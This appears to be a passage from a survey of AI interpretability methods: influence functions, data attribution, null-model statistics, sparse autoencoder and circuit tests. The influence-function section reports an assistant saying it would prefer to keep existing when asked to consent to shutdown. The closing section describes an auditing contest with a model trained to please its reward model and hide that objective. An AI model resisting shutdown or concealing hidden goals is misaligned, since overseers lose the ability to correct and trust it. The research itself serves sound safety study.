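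In 2025 George Wang and colleagues calculated the coefficient for each attention head in a two-layer language model. Heads of the same type had similar curves. Heads with high values tended to memorise common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps, while those with low values tended to follow simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. The method also led the researchers to a previously undescribed circuit for such sequences. This is good evidence that the coefficient can guide a search, but estimating it for each head takes a lot of computation, and so far the method has worked only on toy models. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have matched the coefficient to events only after training and have not yet used it to predict a transition.

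### Testing a developmental claim by changing the training

If structure X produced ability Y, preventing X from forming should prevent or delay Y. Chen and colleagues tested such a claim in 2024 on models that learn to fill in hidden words. Attention patterns that follow the grammar of the sentence emerged abruptly, shortly before the models did better on a grammar test. When the researchers suppressed these patterns during training, the improvement came later. Removing the patterns after training would have shown only that the finished model depends on them.

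Blocking a component may also slow learning in general, in which case a delay in learning grammar would be weak evidence that grammar depends on that component. Researchers therefore need a comparison run that blocks something of similar importance, and a check on abilities that shouldn't depend on the component.

Researchers can study how training produced a property by changing the training data. In 2022 Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences and varied how the items were distributed. In-context learning emerged only if the same items recurred close together and there were many rare kinds of item. With evenly spread data, the models stored the answers in their weights. A 2023 study showed that in-context learning could fade with further training after it had emerged.

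Such experiments are rare at a realistic scale because each condition needs its own training run. In one exception, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, using different filters to remove texts related to biological hazards. The filtered models didn't acquire the knowledge that the researchers used as a proxy for dangerous expertise, and that knowledge was hard to restore by fine-tuning. This shows that the removed texts were collectively necessary for acquiring it under these conditions, but it doesn't show which texts mattered.

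Removing data can also affect what a model learns from the rest. Borkar and colleagues found in 2025 that deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of what remained. Researchers who measure only the targeted property would miss this effect.

### Deriving the influence function

Retraining a large model once for every training example, leaving out that example each time, is impossible in practice. Influence functions use only the finished model to estimate how leaving out an example would change it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) sets out the classical derivation in four steps.

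1. Training finds the weights θ\* that minimise the average loss *J* over *N* examples. At a minimum the gradient, which records how the loss changes as each weight increases, is zero: ∇*J*(θ\*) = 0.
2. Add an example *z* with a small weight ε. The new minimum θ must satisfy ∇*J*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0, where *L* is the loss on that example.
3. If the weights move by only a small amount Δ, then ∇*J* changes by about *H*Δ. *H* is the Hessian, a table that records how steeply the loss curves in every direction. Therefore *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ\*) ≈ 0, and Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ\*).
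4. Let *f* be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. It changes by about ∇*f* · Δ.

Dividing by ε gives the influence of *z* on *f*:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*)

A training example has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that changes the model's answer. The Hessian accounts for weights moving easily along flat directions of the loss and hardly at all along steep ones.

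The approximation is accurate when the added example is one of many and so has little effect on the trained weights. A model with one weight illustrates this. Let the loss on an example *x* be ½(θ − *x*)², so that training sets θ to the average of the examples. With the examples 2, 4 and 6, θ\* is 4 and *H* is 1. Adding the example 10 with ε = 1/3 gives an estimated shift of 6/3 = 2, but the true average rises to 5.5, a shift of 1.5. With 300 examples averaging 4 and ε = 1/300, the estimated shift would be 0.0200 and the true shift 0.0199.

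### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum and that only one set of weights is best. In practice, developers usually stop training before it converges, and many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse.

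Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced *H* with *G* + λ*I*, where *G* is a simpler measure of curvature that is never negative, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ here is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse. With this change, the calculation estimates how the weights would move if the model learned from *z* while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to their current values. It no longer estimates what a new training run would produce.

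*G* is still as large as *H*. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's table with two small ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For example, a weight matrix in GPT-2 small that connects 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million weights. Its exact table would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small tables have a total of 10 million. Grosse and colleagues used a more accurate version, EK-FAC, which estimates the curvature along each main direction separately.

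Their estimates matched the answer to the modified question about as well as those from an older method that took far longer. Estimates that left out the curvature matched it less well. The researchers didn't compare their estimates with actual retraining, which would have taken too much computation, and previous studies had found that influence functions predicted its results poorly.

### What influence functions found in large models

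Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential training texts merely shared phrases with the reply, such as a news story about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential texts shared a theme with the reply. In the top-ranked text, from a science fiction novel, a ship's computer named Hal asks its departing crew to stay, and in another a man is close to death in a desert.

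Larger models showed the same shift from shared words to shared meaning in programming, mathematics and other languages. The influence was also spread over many texts, so typical answers didn't come from copying a few of them. The researchers concluded that role play of this kind comes mainly from imitating similar passages, not from sophisticated planning.

This conclusion is limited because the reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the calculation covered only the MLP weights of smaller models before fine-tuning and a fraction of their training data. The calculation can help explain how the assistant became able to give such a reply, but not why it did. Because the method describes small changes around the finished weights, Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit. Checkpoints are better for explaining how induction heads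 formed.

Unexpectedly, a text had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that mentions the presidency and then George Washington could be influential, but the same phrases in the opposite order had almost no effect.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether texts with high influence scores contain what the model learned from. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. One construction was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. Removing those sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy on the construction from 86% to 54%, close to guessing, so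 the model had evidently learned the rule from them. They then tested whether influence functions would pick out the same sentences.

The results depended on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, although a search engine that only matches words found them every time. Many of the influential sentences without reflexives were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself" and not "herself". K-FAC was the most reliable method overall, and comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the worst.

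Facts were harder, at no more than 35%. Of the influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", two-thirds mentioned only one of the two places, and 19% mentioned both. Some were as short as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the scoring method gives too much weight to short texts. Other groups had already found that influence functions often miss documents that state a fact, and that word matching retrieves them better. But a model doesn't always learn a fact from the texts that state it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the model may often have guessed from other associations. The experiment used one seed per model size and fairly small models, and the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

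### Retraining on many subsets

Researchers can avoid the approximations by actually retraining. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one example and trains again, but it fails when two examples do the same job. Suppose that texts A and B both state a fact, with these invented results:

| Texts in the training data | Probability that the model states the fact |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| Only A | 90% |
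| Only B | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing either text alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, just as removing one attention head can show no effect when a backup takes over. Ilyas and colleagues proposed a better method in 2022, called datamodels. They trained many models on random subsets of the data and fitted a linear formula:

output ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_N*x*_N

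where *xᵢ* is 1 if example *i* was in the subset and 0 if not. In the table, the average is 90% with A and 50% without it, so A receives a weight of 40 points, and so does B.

Datamodels need far too many training runs to be practical for a large language model. TRAK, from 2023, needs only a few. It treats each trained model as approximately linear, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages the resulting estimates.

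Researchers can also use retraining to check estimates that take less computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing an example of it. Removing the sentences with the highest influence scores and retraining harmed the model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. This is direct evidence that the scores had identified useful data, but the check took about 5,700 GPU hours.

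### Searching for verbatim matches

OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that also appear in the model's output, but it doesn't estimate their influence. It uses a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in the training text, to find the longest match for a phrase without reading the whole collection. It keeps only matches that are not part of longer ones. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it found phrases such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

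A long match with unusual wording suggests memorisation, but a short one may be a common phrase that the model would have produced without the matching document. Documents can also influence an output without matching it. When Barez and colleagues applied influence functions to a translation from English to Chinese, the influential texts were other English sentences with Chinese translations, none of which matched the output. A verbatim search also can't explain how a model combined several sources.

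### Responsible in one run, or on average

Even a perfect attribution method needs a precise question, such as whether to measure a document's effect in one training run or its average effect across many. These can differ because data used late in training influences a model more. Suppose a model was trained on a document about a rare disease just before training ended, and the document raised the probability of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If developers shuffled the data and trained a hundred new models, the document would usually come earlier, and its average effect might be only 3 points.

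Both numbers are correct, but they serve different purposes. Someone asking why this particular model gave an answer, perhaps to settle a complaint, needs the 20-point figure, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs the 3-point figure. Biderman and colleagues point out that datamodels and TRAK estimate effects across reshuffled runs, whereas a newer method by Ilyas and Engstrom holds the actual run fixed, and that researchers often confuse the two kinds of estimate.

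Influence functions don't fit either description well. They use only the final weights, so they treat an example from the first day of training like one from the last. TracIn, a method from 2020, comes closer to the actual run because it adds up contributions from its checkpoints:

score(*z*) = Σ*ₜ* η*ₜ* ∇*L*(test example, θ*ₜ*) · ∇*L*(*z*, θ*ₜ*)

where θ*ₜ* are the weights at checkpoint *t* and η*ₜ* is the size of the training steps at that point. A positive score means that learning from *z* also reduced the loss on the test example. The method needs no Hessian, but it misses whatever happened between the checkpoints.

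Because the methods can disagree, a researcher could try several and report only the one that supports their claim about which data a model relied on. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out this risk, and its results suggest that one family of methods may give an incomplete picture. Researchers can guard against selective reporting by choosing the question and the method before they see any scores.

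### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues consider most circuit research merely descriptive. They propose judging progress by what researchers can do with their knowledge of training. At the lowest level, researchers can predict a property of a model before training finishes, and ideally before it starts. At the next level, they can notice that training is heading toward an undesirable result and redirect it. At the highest level, they can choose a property in advance and design a training procedure that reliably produces it.

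Developers can forecast a model's overall loss well from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. They can also predict performance on some benchmarks. In 2024 Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task to make an ability appear earlier, and used the size of this shift to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

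The Pythia team predicted that models would memorise more of the data used late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of data order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Predicting exactly which passages a model will memorise remains unsolved. Most evidence that internal changes precede new abilities, including the grokking measures, comes from analysing training runs after they finished, so it doesn't yet count as prediction.

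Interventions during training have worked in experiments. The altered keys changed when induction heads formed, and suppressing grammatical attention patterns delayed an ability. In a more practical example, Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors found directions in activation space for traits such as flattery. Movement along such a direction during fine-tuning indicated that the model was acquiring the trait, and steering along it during training limited how much of the trait the model acquired. Barez and colleagues describe a complete procedure in which developers monitor a quantity, set limits in advance, intervene when the quantity crosses them, and check the result. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

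Design has advanced least. *Deep Ignorance* comes close for one property, since the researchers decided what the models should not know and chose the data accordingly. But leaving something out is easier than producing a precise pattern of behaviour. For example, Biderman and colleagues describe an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics do. Matching the share of women in the training data to the target doesn't achieve this, and nobody knows what share would. *Patterning* (2026) starts from the desired structure and works back to the data, using measurements of how a model's internal structure responds to changes in its training data. It also targets the local learning coefficient, which in the Bayesian theory determines which of several equally accurate solutions is selected. Developers could also find a successful recipe by trying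 thousands of combinations, but Biderman and colleagues would not count that as understanding unless somebody could explain why it works.

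## Testing whether a finding could be a statistical artefact

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis methods of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations. Those methods tested each spot separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some spots passed by chance.

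*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They split each layer's activations into principal components and found some that correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

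The correlations are weak and would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network scrambles each word's vector in much the same way every time, so a probe can still learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The vectors do contain this information, but it didn't come from training. To find out what training contributed, investigators have to compare the trained network not just with guessing but also with a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question.

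### Four ways a finding can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems because they need different remedies. The most familiar is estimation error. A result may depend on the random seed, the choice of examples or the settings, or the investigator may have run hundreds of tests and reported only those that passed. Better statistics can usually fix these errors.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation a method allows fits badly. For example, a search for a single direction representing the day of the week will do poorly if the network arranges the seven days in a circle.

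A study can also draw a conclusion that its measurements don't support, for instance that a network computes a concept because a probe can read that concept from the activations. The result on random BERT combines this mistake with estimation error.

The remaining problem is non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper describes this as the deepest of the four problems because collecting more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Non-identifiability has two sources.

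One source of statistical artefacts is underspecification, which mainly affects predictive methods such as probes. Many directions can separate the same 300 sentences but classify the next 300 differently. Allowing only simple explanations, as regularisation does for probes, reduces the problem.

Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods. It occurs when a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because it may leave out much of what the network is doing. Investigators have to run more tests, usually with more targeted interventions.

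### Questions, admissible explanations and a measure of error

To say whether an explanation is unique, one first has to say what it must explain. The paper proposes that every interpretability study makes three choices, whether or not it states them: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to admit, and how to measure a wrong answer. An explanation *e* then has an average error:

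error(*e*) = average over the questions of the mismatch between the network's answer and *e*'s prediction

In a probing study, the questions are about labels, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and an error is a wrong label. In a circuit study, the questions are about the network's output after ablating everything outside the circuit, and the allowed explanations are parts of the network. A study is misspecified if even the best explanation has a high error, and identifiable if exactly one explanation achieves the lowest error.

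The paper illustrates this with a small system. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. There are four candidate circuits, and components outside a circuit stay at 0. The last two columns show each circuit's output when *X* is 0 and an investigator forces one component to 1. The real system outputs 1 in both cases.

| Circuit | Output on ordinary inputs | Prediction with *A* forced to 1 | Prediction with *B* forced to 1 |
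|---|---|---|---|
| *A* only | Always right | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| *B* only | Always right | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | Wrong when *X* is 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

On ordinary inputs, three circuits are perfect explanations: *A* alone, *B* alone, and *A* and *B* together. Preferring small circuits doesn't identify the right one, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally small, and it would rule out the circuit with both, which is the only complete answer. Forcing single components to 1 leaves only that circuit. As long as some admissible explanation passes every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

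### The testing procedure, worked through

Suppose researchers want to know whether a 12-layer language model learned during training to represent the sentiment of film reviews. The numbers in this example are invented.

Researchers begin by writing down the claim, the data and the analysis before they see any results. "Training made sentiment easier for a linear probe to read" is testable, but "the model understands sentiment" is too vague. Exploratory work can skip this step because its purpose is to find hypotheses, but someone must then test them on other data.

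Next they choose a null model. Different null models answer different questions:

| Null model | What it means if the trained model does better |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed something |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| One layer re-initialised | The finding depends on what that layer learned |
| An early checkpoint | The property developed or grew after that checkpoint |
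| Shuffled labels | The probe is not just fitting noise |

Researchers can also test claims about single neurons by rotating the activations at random, which mixes the neurons together. This doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because the probe does equally well on rotated activations. The control tasks used with probes follow the same logic as the table, but they change the labels instead of the network.

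The investigators then run the whole analysis again on the null model, including any search for the best layer or settings. Their probe is right on 85% of reviews. Compared with guessing, that is a gain of 35 percentage points. But on 20 copies of the network with random weights, the same procedure gives an average of 68% and a best score of 72%, so training accounts for about 17 points. To test whether the difference could be chance, they calculate

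*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (number of null models + 1)

None of the 20 reaches 85%, so *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is the smallest value 20 null models can give.

Testing all 12 layers separately creates a multiple-testing problem. If the investigators correct for it by dividing the 5% threshold by 12, they need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass. To save computation, they can instead record the score of the best layer in each random network and compare the trained network's best layer with those scores. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough, and it accounts for the search across layers because each random network's best layer was also picked from 12.

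The investigators also check individual components, 50 in each layer, for a correlation with sentiment. At the 5% level, 600 tests would give 30 false positives on average if no component were correlated with sentiment. If 41 components pass, most are probably false positives, and the investigators can't tell which from the list. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a component passes only if its *p* is below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it will miss weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep the average share of false positives among the reported findings below 5%.

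With 1,000 independent test reviews, the 95% interval around the probe's 85% accuracy runs from about 83% to 87%. This interval doesn't account for how the result might differ with another training run of the same model.

Finally, they try the probe on new data, here restaurant reviews:

| Test data | Guessing | Random networks (average) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 68% | 85% |
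| Restaurant reviews | 50% | 55% | 79% |

The probes on random networks lose most of their advantage, presumably because they had learned words specific to films. The trained network's probe loses much less. That smaller loss supports the claim better than the original 85% does, because a list of film words can't explain it.

None of this requires retraining the language model, and several of the null models take no more compute than running the network once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore argues that the procedure is computationally feasible for large models too.

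### Probes tested against random networks

The paper applied the test to three probing tasks. For sentiment, it compared BERT with 100 randomly re-initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. The probe's accuracy on these sentences was therefore not good evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though it may well do so.

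For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the word vectors, and random layers preserve it.

In the last task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The null model kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers. Probes scored about 0.45 on the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the vectors had passed through random layers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. The trained layers therefore add geographical structure, but much of what a probe reads was already in the word vectors. Those vectors are also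 learned in training, so the result shows that some of what the model learned about geography is in them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The features of a sparse autoencoder come without labels, so researchers often judge the autoencoder by how well a language model can describe them. Another model then uses each description to predict whether the feature is active on marked words. A high score seems to show that the autoencoder has found something real in the model being studied.

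*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. In a control that replaced every word vector with fresh noise each time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks' features could therefore be described because each word always had the same vector, not because the network had computed anything interesting.

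Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens activate a feature, which the usual scores leave out. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers claim that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders have found something in a trained model, not that they find nothing there. Text may also be an unusually easy case, because words recur. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

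Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the feature directions started at random values and could move only a limited distance during training. This autoencoder's features scored 0.88 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder's, and it was about as good for editing one fact about a city without changing others.

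The restriction was fairly loose, so this result does not prove that learning the directions achieves nothing. A direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. Fully random directions did match the ordinary ones in a test that used the single best feature to classify texts. But with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit almost any category by luck, which is another, less obvious case of multiple testing.

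The researchers also tested whether good reconstruction means an autoencoder has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

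A circuit is also a claim that one can test statistically. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote down three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- *Equivalence.* On a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining network bears no relation to the full model's score.
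- *Minimality.* Each connection in the circuit matters more than most connections added at random. Because this means testing every connection, the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction.

They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in small transformers whose weights the developers had compiled from a known program. The other four came from published studies of trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
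|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits passed, which shows that the tests are possible to pass and makes the other circuits' failures informative. A pass is less informative because it means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study, failed every test.

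A circuit can fall short of these strict standards and still be far better than chance, so the researchers also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model. Both circuits were also larger than necessary. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit, or half of those from the greater-than circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

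One result casts doubt on a common argument for circuits, that removing them destroys the behaviour. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with those from a slightly altered prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's. This did not happen with zero ablation, so the size of the damage can't be the only measure of a circuit's quality.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

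Comparing a circuit with random ones can show that it is better than chance, but not that it is the only good one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) looked for other good circuits in networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

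The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as circuit analysis usually does. Of all the possible sub-networks, 85 computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted every reading consistent with the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out, as in causal abstraction. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 different places where one or the other fitted, each with a perfect score for interchange interventions. This problem differs from the one Sutter and colleagues proved, because it doesn't depend on a powerful map from activations to variables.

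The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding more than four gates didn't reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers examined only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did.

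The explanations disagree less than the total of 45,543 suggests. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings. Many pairs differ only in whether the last neuron computes "not *A*" or "*B* and not *A*", where *A* and *B* are the neurons that feed it. The outputs of these two gates differ only when *A* and *B* are both 0, which never happens in that circuit on a normal input. An investigator could set both to 0 and see which reading is right. The 159 perfect fits are more troubling because they had already passed an intervention test and include two different algorithms.

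Larger models may be different, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives reason to doubt it. It proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer scores clearly above the alternatives, that small difference in output doesn't change the prediction.

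*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternatives in pre-trained language models from three families by testing every subset of a selected group of neurons for each natural-language question. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so explanations of confident answers may be somewhat easier to identify.

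### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues respond to their own result by suggesting that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, it may not matter that other explanations would do as well. Physicists find both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics useful, even though the two describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions.

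The comparison holds only if the rival explanations are interchangeable for every intended use. In the system with two copies of the input, the circuits "*A* only" and "*B* only" give the same ordinary outputs, so either is good enough for predicting them. But a developer who believes the first explanation and removes *A* to disable the behaviour will fail, because *B* still produces it.

Evidence from language models is divided. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and the discovery method returned circuits with different structures. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, these circuits were functionally interchangeable. If that is typical, it matters little which of the equivalent circuits a discovery method returns.

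In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached a different conclusion for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of the same model. The study used 15,840 combinations of analysis choices, such as the ablation method and the measure of success, and every option came from a published implementation. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and used a set rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers contain the mechanism and how widely it is spread.

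Two randomly chosen combinations that each produced a statement disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the mechanism is in the early layers (41%), followed by the late layers (28%). Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. The circuits' behaviour also agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, so they were not interchangeable.

Some of this disagreement arises because the circuits were selected using different measures. Over half of the circuits that passed Mahale's selection did so on comprehensiveness alone, which measures how much damage removing a circuit does. The components whose removal does the most damage may not be the ones that can perform the task on their own. But when Mahale compared only circuits chosen with the same measure, 59% of pairs still disagreed. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about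 whether the mechanism was in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry information about the model, but not enough for an auditor to rely on one analyst's choice. The study covers one task in one small model, so it is too early to say that circuits in general fail the test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical outlook behind the reply, but points out that a test of usefulness, like any other test, can produce false positives if it has no null model. The paper also recommends that researchers who can't single out one explanation report every explanation that fits. For the system with two copies, an honest report based on ordinary inputs would be that either component is sufficient, and that the evidence doesn't show whether the system uses one or both.

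## Testing methods on systems whose answer is known

To test whether a method would find a mechanism that is there, researchers need a system whose workings they already know, so that they can check the method's answer. Comparing a trained network with a random one can't test this, although it can show that a method finds structure where there is none.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

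In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of their own field, neuroscience, in this way on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers.

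Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of an animal. They recorded every transistor in the processor running the games and checked whether standard analyses would lead them to the engineers' description of it.

| Analysis | Apparent discovery | What was really going on |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type, and the groups mix local and global wiring |
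| Disabling one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | They belong to simple general functions, such as adders |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlating transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | Very simple interactions produce the same pattern |
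| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future (Granger causality) | A map of influences between regions | Some links were right, but the map for Pitfall missed a real one |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its read–write signal | The signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

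In the second and most instructive analysis, the researchers forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and a single game for 186. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would misdescribe them, because a transistor in an adder matters to any program that needs that particular addition. Correcting for chance would not prevent this mistake, because the simulation is deterministic and the effect is perfectly repeatable.

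Ablating an attention head is a similar experiment, and a head that matters for only one of the tested tasks may also have a more general function. Relating one neuron to one property resembles the brightness analysis. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could change any part of the processor, as researchers can with an open model, but this was not enough for their methods to explain how it worked.

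The analogy is limited because engineers designed the chip in modules, whereas nobody designed the mechanisms in a trained network. Disabling one transistor also often stops the chip, while a network's backup components can hide the damage. In addition, the only behaviours the experiment tested were whole games. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Language model researchers can write prompts that isolate one operation and can test a specific hypothesis. The study is therefore strong evidence against running standard analyses and hoping that an explanation emerges, but much weaker evidence against patching with well-matched prompts.

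### Auditing contests

A trained network has no design diagram to check findings against. To test a method, researchers can plant a known behavior in a model, making a "model organism" such as a sleeper agent, and see whether someone who doesn't know what they planted can find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues held a contest to find a language model's hidden objective. They had given the model the objective of pleasing its reward model (the program that scores answers during training), called reward-model sycophancy, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. Some other techniques in the contest were black-box, such as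 having the model write the user's next message. This can work because a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

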